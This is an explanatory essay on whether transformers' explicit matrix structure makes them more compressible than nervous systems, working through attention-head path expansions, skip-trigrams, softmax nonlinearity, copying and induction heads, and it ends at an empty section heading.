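# Whether transformers' explicit linear-algebraic structure makes them more compressible than biological nervous systems

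## What the claim says and what compression means

A transformer is a kind of artificial neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions, most often of the next piece of text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Most of their arithmetic is multiplying vectors by matrices and adding the results, and the model's owner can read every number in those matrices from a file. An animal's nervous system also computes with many simple connected units, but these are living cells that fire at irregular moments, and nobody can read off the strengths of their synapses in bulk. Some writers conclude that a transformer should be easier to summarize than a brain. They expect that an account of what the network does can be much shorter than the list of its billions of numbers, and that the linear algebra will help in finding it.

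Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, would benefit most if the claim were true. So far they have explained how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) accurately describes these models as chains of many simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers. The models therefore show that simple steps can add up to something very hard to understand. Whether they can still be summarized briefly is a separate question that depends on what the steps are.

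### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix, $W_E$, assigns each token a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) reports that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

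Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices of its own: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$, a head first computes a score for each pair of positions,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j ,$$

and a function called softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. (Working models also rescale the scores and block each position from looking ahead.) The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

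$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

An attention head's weights affect its attention scores only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$, which interpretability researchers call the QK circuit. Once the head attends to a token, the weights affect what it outputs only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit.

The other kind of layer is the feed-forward layer, or MLP. It processes each position separately and computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function applied to each number individually. An MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions. Before each layer, layer normalization centres the stream's vector and divides it by its standard deviation. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for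 the next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers of each kind.

So three operations in the network are not matrix products or sums: the softmax, the activation function and the division in layer normalization. (The attention scores are a matrix product, but the stream appears in it twice, so they are not linear in the input either.) Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". Each layer affects later ones only by adding to the stream, so they multiply the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one to get a "virtual weight", which gives the direct effect of the earlier layer on the later one, however many layers lie between them.

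### Why a transformer might be easier to summarize

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) sets out the practical side of the case. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists six advantages he has over a neuroscientist, besides not needing animals. He can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli, with no noise or synaptic fatigue, and return to the same unchanged neurons later. He has the strength and sign of every connection, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would show only which cells connect. Many artificial neurons share the same weights, so he needs to study only one from each set. He can start from random noise and optimize an input until a chosen neuron responds strongly, which separates what causes the neuron to respond from what only correlates with its response. He can delete neurons, force them to a value or edit single weights.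 Colleagues elsewhere can also study the identical network. For example, anyone who opens the image classifier InceptionV1 will find the same car detector at unit 447 of layer 4c.

Only one of the six items on the list, shared weights, bears on compression. The other five concern how easily a researcher can get at facts about the network, and a network could have all five and still have no summary shorter than itself. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which shares weights by applying one detector at every place in the image. Olah estimates that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counts about 1,000 of them in InceptionV1, against some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he labels a rough note, also describes a recurring pattern of connections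 that can simplify early-vision circuits by as much as 50 times. Both reductions shorten the description, but they come from repetition in image networks. A transformer has less repetition, because although it applies the same matrices at every token position, nothing in its design makes one row of a matrix resemble the next.

Olah made much the same case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot figure out the models, they probably cannot figure out the brain. The attendee, a neuroscientist, accepts this as a technical point, since researchers can freeze and reset a model and run far more controlled experiments on it than on a mouse. The attendee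 also remarks that artificial and biological networks both spread their representations over many units, which makes them equally painful to understand.

A bolder argument answers the common complaint that language models are "giant inscrutable matrices". Its premise is that neither evolution nor engineers have found general intelligence in anything other than large numbers of simple connected units. If intelligence has to take that form, language models should be compared with other systems of the same form, and those look harder to interpret. Spiking neurons work asynchronously, and in analog hardware even reading the strength of a connection is laborious. On this view, synchronous matrix operations are the most interpretable option that anyone knows how to build, and the remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts all of human writing has to encode a great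 deal about the world, and any other system that predicted it equally well would be just as hard to understand at first.

That last step is in tension with the inference from linear algebra to compression. If the content of the training text sets the difficulty, it also sets a minimum length for any faithful description, whether that content is stored in matrices or in cells. On this view, the matrix form makes a transformer easier to work on but leaves its shortest description about as long. One objection to this view is that interpretability researchers report a good deal of messy structure in trained models that the content does not obviously require. The usual example is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them.

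### Replies from the side of the brain

One reply to the bolder argument is that asynchrony may be an implementation detail. Programmers can ignore much of a processor's timing behaviour, and a good description of a brain might similarly leave out the timing of spikes. The belief that asynchronous networks are harder to interpret rests mostly on intuition, since nobody has trained one to do anything comparable and then tried to interpret it. But the reply is also a hunch, and nobody has yet produced such a description of a whole brain.

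People with a background in neuroscience argue that brains, though very hard to measure, are easier than artificial networks to summarize at the level of the whole system. The substantia nigra, a small midbrain structure, does a specific job and sits in the same place across people and even across species. Genes lay down most of the long-range wiring before birth. After that, a neuron can change its local connections but cannot move the far end of its axon to another part of the brain, which is why recovery from a stroke depends largely on tissue at the edge of the damage. But in an artificial network, training can put a given function anywhere, or in several places at once, and a second training run may well put it somewhere else.

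The counter-reply is that a brain with fixed wiring can still learn many different functions. Artificial networks also have completely fixed wiring, and they learn a very wide range of things by changing only the strengths of their connections. The animals people regard as clever also tend to have more undifferentiated, flexible tissue, which may matter, though neuroscientists dispute how flexible the cortex really is. Modularity plausibly does help describe the brain at low resolution, but it is much less clear that it helps describe what a particular patch of cortex computes.

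In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, Quintin Pope argues from early findings in neuroscience. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Pope compares this to looking for a reward signal in alien AIs that nobody can pause, copy or re-run, using 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per machine, each far larger than the circuits it touches. Few people would expect that search to succeed. He considers four explanations: larger networks may be easier to interpret in general, brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of equal size, the brain results may be less impressive than they seem, or neuroscience may have had more effort put into it. He grants that overselling and publication bias probably account for part of the record,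 but thinks a real difference between brains and artificial networks remains, partly because neurons connect sparsely and because widespread activity uses more energy, which favours keeping a computation in one place.

Sparse wiring can directly shorten a description, because the description can skip connections that don't exist. The electrode results are less relevant to length. A commenter on Pope's essay distinguishes "ersatz" interpretability, which collects clues such as "the network probably registers a curve here", from "real" interpretability, which explains the system completely. Pope answers that these are two ends of one scale, and that better explanations cover more of the factors that determine behaviour. That seems right, and it puts the Olds and Milner result near the low end of the scale. "Current here is rewarding" is a very short description of a rat's brain, but it leaves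 out almost everything the rat does. Comparing it with a description of a transformer would require both descriptions to be equally accurate.

Transformers and nervous systems may both lack a useful short description. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that a complex agent interacting with its environment is plausibly computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that environment. The essay allows that coarse-grained models might still make robust predictions. If the argument is right, it applies to animals as much as to machines, and a transformer's explicit matrices don't provide a more efficient way to predict its behaviour than running it.

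### Access, exact decomposition and compression

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three properties as one. A system is accessible if a researcher can read every weight and activation. It is exactly decomposable if its computation can be rewritten as separate terms that add up to the same output. It is compressible if a description shorter than its full list of parameters reproduces its behaviour to a stated accuracy. Transformers are completely accessible and to a large extent exactly decomposable, but the claim requires them to be compressible.

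Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone can have access to every byte of a compiled program and still not understand what it does. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that years of mechanistic work have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, even though researchers had access to the weights. "Failed" is too strong for the small models that researchers have reverse-engineered, but the complaint is a fair warning against expecting access alone to produce a summary.

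The residual stream at any layer is exactly the sum of everything that the earlier layers added, but John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, questions what it is linear with respect to. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up, every later layer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly, so most of the terms in the sum change. If the network were linear in the useful sense, the stream at a later layer would shift by $v$, or by some simple function of $v$. Hewitt points out that even a network with no residual connections is a sum of its layers' outputs, if the last layer has a weight of one and all the others zero, so being a sum says little about a network's structure.

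He also denies that layers write linearly, because of normalization, but whether he is right depends on the model's design. His formula normalizes the MLP's output. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability work, instead normalizes each layer's input, so the layer's output is a linear function of its internal activations. His main objection applies to both designs. The sum is exact for the input on which it was computed, but it cannot by itself be used to predict anything about the next input.

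For compression, information theory supplies a definition. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use the standard two-part form: a model $M$ compresses data $D$ if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D),$$

where $L$ is length in bits, $L(M)$ is the cost of writing the model down and $L(D \mid M)$ is the cost of recording whatever the model gets wrong. A language model is itself an $M$ in this sense, since it makes text more predictable and so shortens the record of it. Compressing the language model is a different task. There the network's own behaviour takes the place of the data, and the question is whether something shorter than the network can stand in for it. If $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its list of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the error that one is willing to accept, the length that matters is

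$$C_\varepsilon(f) = \min\{\,L(M) : \mathrm{error}(M, f) \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

and the network is compressible at error $\varepsilon$ if $C_\varepsilon(f)$ is smaller than $L(\theta)$. Without a stated $\varepsilon$ the definition is empty, because "it predicts text" is a description of every language model. One also has to say how to measure the error. An average over ordinary text is a much gentler test than a guarantee for every possible input.

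An exact rewriting of a model can be much longer than the model itself. The simplest possible transformer has an embedding, an unembedding and no layers in between, so its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a stream of 10 dimensions, each of the two matrices holds 10,000 numbers, for a total of 20,000. Multiplying them gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table that lists, for every token, the score of every possible successor. The table is exact and easy to read, since a single entry shows how strongly "Barack" predicts "Obama". But it has a million entries, 50 times as many numbers as the model. In a realistic case, Elhage and colleagues calculate that the expanded OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare the resulting understanding to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database. The algorithm is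 fully understood, but there are far too many entries for anyone to hold in their head.

The toy model's linear structure alone makes its description only slightly shorter. One can apply any invertible 10-by-10 change of coordinates to the stream and undo it in the unembedding without changing any logit, so 100 of the 20,000 numbers are redundant, or half a percent. Any further reduction depends on the values of the weights, which training determines. If dropping seven of the ten dimensions changes no logit by more than 0.1, then about 6,000 numbers describe the model to within that error. Because the weights form matrices, linear algebra provides good methods for finding such dimensions. If the weights were random, all ten dimensions would matter about equally and no such shortcut would exist. The table of a million entries would be equally exact in both cases.

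Understanding also depends on more than the length of a description. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand. Both produce a shorter text, but only Kepler's can be used to predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann say many deep learning systems have "opaque understanding", meaning that they predict well but their models are too large and tangled to pass on to anyone. They attribute this to training that rewards accuracy but doesn't require an explanation. Compressing a network can be like the stenographer's shorthand, as when someone stores every weight with fewer digits. One can also compress the wrong object, or at least a different one. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that the compact description of a trained network is the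 recipe that produced it, and the same idea applies to a genome and the brain that grows from it.

To compare a transformer with a nervous system, we need to ask how much of each one's computation we can rewrite exactly, what prevents an exact rewrite, and how short a description can be while staying within a stated error. We can rewrite all of the toy model's computation exactly and describe it with at most 19,900 numbers. For a brain, we mostly lack the exact equations we would need to start from. Adding a single attention layer to the toy model introduces the softmax, the first component that can prevent an exact rewrite.

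## A one-layer attention-only transformer: the exact expansion into paths

The smallest transformer with attention has an embedding, one layer of attention heads and an unembedding. Elhage and colleagues trained several such models to analyze them. Their usual one has 12 heads of dimension 64, a residual stream of 768 dimensions (12 × 64), a context of 2,048 tokens and no MLPs. They leave biases and layer normalization out of the algebra, since both merge into neighbouring weights apart from a scaling factor. Softmax is then the only operation that isn't a matrix product or a sum.

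### Multiplying out the layers

The usual description of an attention layer makes it hard to see that the heads work separately. In that description each head produces a vector of 64 numbers at each position, the layer stacks the 12 vectors into one of 768, and one large output matrix multiplies the stack. But one can cut the matrix into 12 blocks, multiply each head's vector $r^h$ by its own block, and add the results:

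$$\left[W_O^1,\ \dots,\ W_O^{12}\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h .$$

Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The sum is better for understanding the layer because it shows that no head's output depends on any other head in the same layer.

Three multiplications take place inside a head. $W_V$ turns the stream at each source position $j$ into 64 numbers, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ average these over the source positions, and $W_O$ turns the average back into 768 numbers for position $i$. The attention weights act across positions and treat every coordinate alike, whereas $W_V$ and $W_O$ act on the coordinates and treat every position alike. The two kinds of step can therefore go in any order, and the head collapses to

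$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ pairs a matrix that mixes positions with a matrix that acts on the vector at each position. The result at each position is a weighted sum of the transformed vectors from the source positions.

The attention weights are computed from the scores $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. In a one-layer model, the stream that the heads read contains only embeddings, so $x_i = W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is a vector of 50,000 entries that are all zero except for a one in the entry for the token at position $i$. The score is then $t_i^T (W_E^T W_{QK} W_E)\, t_j$, which is one entry in a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

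The whole model is a product of three factors, one each for unembedding, attention and embedding:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdot(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

The identity in the middle bracket stands for the stream, which carries the embeddings past the attention layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

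Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. For this model, the sum has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each of the 12 heads, and it equals the logits exactly.

### Reading the terms as bigrams and skip-trigrams

The direct path $W_U W_E$ is the zero-layer model's table of bigrams, which are pairs of a token and its successor. In a model with attention heads, the direct path predicts the bigrams that the heads don't.

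Each head has two tables of 50,000 by 50,000. An entry of its QK table, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, is the attention score between the current token (the destination) and an earlier one (the source). An entry of its OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, is how much a source token raises or lowers an output token's logit if the head attends only to that source. Together, the two entries involve three tokens: a source, a later destination, and an output directly after the destination. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, and "keep … in mind" is an example.

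"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports many large entries that make sense. One connects "Israel", a later "K" and the output "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Others come from the way the tokenizer splits text. The name Ralph is one token after a space, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads handle this by attending from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". A few heads depend mostly on position, such as one that attends to the present or the previous token. They can do this because the model adds a position vector to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. It doesn't add one to the input of $W_V$, so position affects where a head attends but has no direct effect on what it writes.

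### Bilinear scores, linear outputs and frozen attention

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either the destination's vector or the source's when the other is fixed. Doubling one vector doubles the score, and doubling both quadruples it. The OV map is linear, so if the attention weights are fixed, doubling a source's vector doubles its contribution to the head's output, and the contributions from different sources add.

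One could run the model twice on the same text, first to record the attention weights and then with those weights frozen in place of the softmax. In the second run, every remaining step is a fixed matrix product or a sum, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, reaches the same conclusion using a diagram notation from physics, and calls the attention layer with frozen weights "completely linear".

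Linearity holds only if the attention weights stay the same when the input changes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 and its OV table entry from "keep" to "mind" is 5, so the head adds 3 to the logit of "mind". If "hold", whose table entry is 1, replaces "keep", the model with frozen attention weights predicts a contribution of 0.6. But the actual model recomputes the attention score, and if "hold" gets a weight of only 0.1, the contribution is 0.1. John Hewitt's objection that a sum computed on one input can't by itself predict the sum on another applies here.

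Frozen patterns are also bulky. A text of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million pairs of a destination with itself or an earlier token. Each of the 12 heads needs a weight for every pair, so a single text takes about 25 million numbers, compared with 2.4 million in the weight matrices of all 12 heads. Freezing is a way to analyse one run of the model, but it would be unworkable as a description of the model.

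### Where softmax breaks additivity

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum over all sources. With only two sources, the attention to one of them depends on its score advantage $d$ over the other:

$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

An advantage of 0 gives a weight of 0.50, an advantage of 2 gives 0.88, and an advantage of 4 gives 0.98.

The position vectors make this a practical problem even with a single layer. If $p_i$ is the position vector at $i$, the score is $(x_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + p_j)$, which expands exactly into four terms. Suppose that the match between the tokens contributes 2 to the advantage and the nearness of the source contributes another 2. These contributions add in the score, but their effects on attention depend on the order in which we count them. Whichever we count first raises attention by 0.38, and the other raises it by only 0.10. Measuring each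 contribution separately doesn't recover the total rise of 0.48 either. Adding each one alone when the scores are otherwise equal gives two gains of 0.38, which sum to 0.76, while removing each one alone from the full score gives two drops of 0.10, which sum to 0.20. We can average over the two orders and credit each contribution with 0.24, but this equal split is only a bookkeeping convention.

The contributions do add on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of the ratio of the two attention weights is exactly the score advantage, 2 + 2 = 4. But the head multiplies its OV outputs by the weights themselves, so this additivity doesn't carry over to the logits.

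Taylor, writing about deeper models, concedes that the expansion "is not technically true as written" once a nonlinearity acts on a sum, but calls the operations that turn scores into attention "pretty linear". That is fair for small contributions. Adding two contributions of 0.2, one after the other, raises the attention by 0.050 and then by 0.049. With contributions of 2, the first raises the attention almost four times as much as the second, and a head that picks out particular tokens needs score differences of at least 2.

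With more sources, the weights also depend on tokens outside the pair. If a third token has the same high score as the source with an advantage of 4, that source's weight drops from 0.98 to 0.50, although its own score hasn't changed. The skip-trigrams in effect compete for attention, which lets a one-layer model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can.

A small example proves it. Let every text begin with A or B, continue with C or D, and then have Q. The next token is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". In a sum of skip-trigrams, each of the four letters adds a fixed amount ($a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$) to the margin of T over F, and Q adds a constant $k$. The correct answers require

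$$a+c+k>0,\quad b+d+k>0,\quad a+d+k<0,\quad b+c+k<0 .$$

No such table exists, because adding the two positive conditions gives $a+b+c+d+2k > 0$, while adding the two negative ones gives $a+b+c+d+2k < 0$.

Two attention heads can solve the task. From Q, the first head gives B a score of 20, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q itself a score of −20. Its OV table maps C to T and D to F, and B to nothing. If B is present, it takes almost all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If A is present, the head attends to C or D and writes the right answer. The second head swaps the scores of A and B and the outputs T and F, so it handles the texts that begin with B. Skip-patterns of four tokens could describe this case, but softmax makes each attention weight depend on every score, and for any fixed pattern length one can construct a task that such patterns can't describe.

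Trained models offer some evidence too. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained one-layer models to identify the name that appeared only once in a sequence. Each sequence had two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, after which the model had to answer. The vocabulary held six names and two markers, and there were 60 possible sequences. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent, while a model with two heads got every sequence right. In the two-head model, one head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name mostly cancels out when the outputs are added.

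Skip-grams can solve this task if they take position into account, although Adhikari takes it as known that they can't. A table that adds 5 to a name in either of the opening places and subtracts 3 from it in the third place would give 5 to the correct name, 2 to the repeated one and 0 to absent ones. This would also explain why one head isn't enough, because attention weights are never negative, so a head that raises a name in one place can't lower it in another. The trained model's subtracting head instead divides its attention between the last name and whichever opening name isn't repeated. In a one-layer head, the opening names' scores before the softmax don't depend on which of them is repeated, so this shift in attention can come only from competition in the softmax. The model therefore used an interaction that the task didn't require. Because the task has 60 possible inputs, this is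 weak evidence about how much language models rely on such interactions. Informal attempts to fit one-layer language models with bigrams and skip-trigrams have achieved only a moderate fit.

### How long the exact description is

The expansion produces a QK table and an OV table for every head, plus one table for the direct path. These 25 tables have 2.5 billion entries each, or 62.5 billion in total, while the model has about 79 million weights. The embedding and the unembedding account for nearly all of those weights, with 38.4 million each.

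A head's table contains far less information than its size suggests. Everything the head moves has to pass through 64 numbers, so the table's rank is at most 64. Multiplying $W_U W_O$ gives a 50,000 by 64 matrix, and multiplying $W_V W_E$ gives a 64 by 50,000 matrix. Together these two matrices hold 6.4 million numbers, which determine all 2.5 billion entries of the table exactly. Elhage and colleagues recommend leaving such products in factored form, which also reduces the computation needed to work with them. For instance, one can find the nonzero eigenvalues of the full table from a 64 by 64 matrix.

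This shortens the table by a factor of about 390, but the factored tables together are still larger than the model they were expanded from. The 24 head tables need 6.4 million numbers each and the direct path needs 76.8 million, for a total of 230 million, nearly three times the number of weights in the model. The total is larger because the embedding or unembedding is multiplied into each head's factors separately, whereas the model stores each of those matrices once and adds only about 197,000 weights per head.

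So the shortest exact description the algebra gives is roughly the original list of weights, minus a little redundancy. Any invertible 64-by-64 change of coordinates inside a head's QK or OV circuit leaves the output unchanged, so 8,192 numbers per head are redundant. A change of coordinates in the stream makes another 590,000 redundant, if we ignore position. The total is about 690,000 of 79 million weights, or a little under one percent. In the toy model with no layers, the same method removed half a percent.

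Further compression requires accepting some error, and the result depends on what the matrices learned in training. The standard singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ranked by size. Taylor cites the Eckart–Young theorem, which guarantees that keeping the $k$ largest pieces gives the best approximation of rank $k$. Elhage and colleagues report that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. This is promising because those two matrices make up 97 percent of the one-layer model. But the theorem's error measure gives a rare token's entries the same weight as those for "the", so a close fit to the matrix doesn't guarantee a close fit to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

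### What factoring costs the model

A complete list of skip-trigrams would need an entry for every combination of source, destination and output, or 125 trillion entries. A head stores a tiny fraction of that, because it splits the three-way function into two parts that share only the source:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

Here $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output. The QK circuit supplies $f_1$ and the OV circuit supplies $f_2$. This is real compression, but of the record of English word patterns, and it causes the model to make mistakes.

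Suppose that one head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and its OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay" for "keep". If both attention weights are 0.8 and the table adds 5 to both outputs, then "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" also gain 4 logits each, because the table's values don't depend on which word the head attends from. The direct path could correct this by favouring "bay" after "at", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in trained heads. They think the trade-off is probably good for the model on balance, though they did not measure how much the errors reduce predictive accuracy.

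A model might also use several heads together to avoid the errors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes, describes toy one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams in which the right output depends on the token that a head attends from. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition. They later issued a correction, because two heads, one that copies tokens and one that suppresses them, can do the whole task perfectly, so the models had not been short of heads. A comment on a follow-up, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, attributes the mistake to treating one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams. If skip-trigrams aren't the natural units of the computation, there is no reason to expect a model to keep them in separate heads.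 This matters for estimating description length, because a computation can look tangled when someone describes it in the wrong terms.

### Ten copying heads

In short, most of the heads in these models copy. When a head attends to a token, its OV circuit raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. Its QK circuit makes it attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copy to a significant degree, which agrees with their reading of the tables.

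The measure uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps onto the logits of the same combination, multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If the number is positive, the tokens in the combination promote themselves as a group. For example, plural words might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong surplus of positive values suggests copying. Adhikari computes

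$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and near 0 if they balance. In the model trained on names, the head that adds names together scores 1 and the head that subtracts the wrong one scores 0.55. A head can therefore score well above zero even though its main job is to push some name's logit down.

Elhage and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which a table for two tokens is enough to show:

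$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet the −1 on its diagonal means that one token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so a positive total shows only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The paper also discusses looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but describes none of the three tests as a fully satisfactory definition. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as copying.

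The description "this head copies" also leaves out much of what the head does. A perfect copier's table would have the same positive number all along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank would be 50,000. The best rank-64 approximation accounts for 64/50,000, or about 0.13%, of the sum of that table's squared entries. When a rank-64 head attends to a token, it can still raise that token's logit more than any other, but it also has to change the logits of many unrelated tokens. The description doesn't specify which ones, so nobody could use it to reconstruct the model's predictions to within a stated error.

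Elhage and colleagues have the tables but no good summary of them, so they call the model a "compressed Chinese room" that they have unpacked into a giant pile of cards. (In John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook.) They therefore compare it with a large database, which seems right for the OV tables but a little generous for the QK tables. A database record can be understood on its own, but a QK entry has meaning only in comparison with the entries for the other tokens in the text, because adding the same number to all of a destination's scores doesn't change its attention weights. For example, a head might link nouns in news articles but do nothing in computer code, because it gives programming keywords a very high score and writes nothing when it attends to them. Someone who read only the noun entries would wrongly predict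 links in source files. To predict correctly, they would also need the keyword entries and would have to know which tokens appear in the same texts.

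## From two layers to GPT-2: how fast the number of paths grows

With a second attention layer, heads can build on each other's output. In the one-layer model every head read only embeddings, so its tables led straight from tokens to tokens. A second-layer head also reads whatever the first-layer heads have added to the stream. The product that gives the logits therefore gains another bracket,

$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h\in H_2}A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h\in H_1}A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E),$$

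where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the sets of heads in the two layers. Multiplying this out gives the direct path and one term for each head on its own, as before. It also gives a term for each pair of heads from different layers:

$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})\otimes(W_U\,W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\,W_E).$$

### How heads compose

Elhage and colleagues call the interaction between heads composition, and name each type after the matrix the later head uses to read the earlier head's output. In Q-composition that matrix is $W_Q$, so the earlier head affects what the later one looks for. In K-composition it is $W_K$, so the earlier head affects which positions match the later head's query. In V-composition it is $W_V$, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved.

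V-composition produces the pair terms. Each has the same form as an ordinary head's term, with an attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and an OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, so the paper calls it a virtual attention head. If two heads each put a weight of 0.8 on the previous token, their virtual head puts at least 0.64 on the token two back. This may be why Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. Virtual heads could also suit small jobs, such as tracking whether a text is in the past or present tense, which takes far fewer than the 64 numbers an ordinary head can copy from one position to another.

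Q- and K-composition don't simplify in this way, because they add terms to the attention scores, which then go through a softmax. Small two-layer models seem to use composition mainly for one of those terms.

### Induction heads

An induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, an induction head at the next "D" attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the logit of "urs". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

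The hard part is finding "urs". A head at the second "D" could easily find the first "D", but it needs the position after it. K-composition solves this in two steps. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token copies "D" into the stream at "urs". The induction head's $W_K$ reads that copy, so the position of "urs" now matches a search for "the token before this one was D". If the first-layer head attends only to the previous token, the score that a destination $i$ gives to a source $j$ contains the term

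$$t_i^T\,\big(W_E^T\,W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}.$$

The table in brackets works as a matcher if each token scores highest against itself.

A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues and proposes a modified attention layer that can do it. The position after a token has to take in that token's identity before any later position can search for it, even when the identity doesn't help predict what comes next.

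Induction heads are the best case so far for a short description. "Find an earlier copy of this token and repeat what followed" is one rule for all 50,000 tokens, whereas skip-trigram tables need a separate entry for each combination. Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also found strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching table and the OV table of every induction head, as the rule requires. They had selected these heads for strong K-composition, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the test could have failed. The rule leaves out some behavior, since some induction heads match on more than one preceding token and some repeat sequences only approximately.

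### What each kind of term contributes

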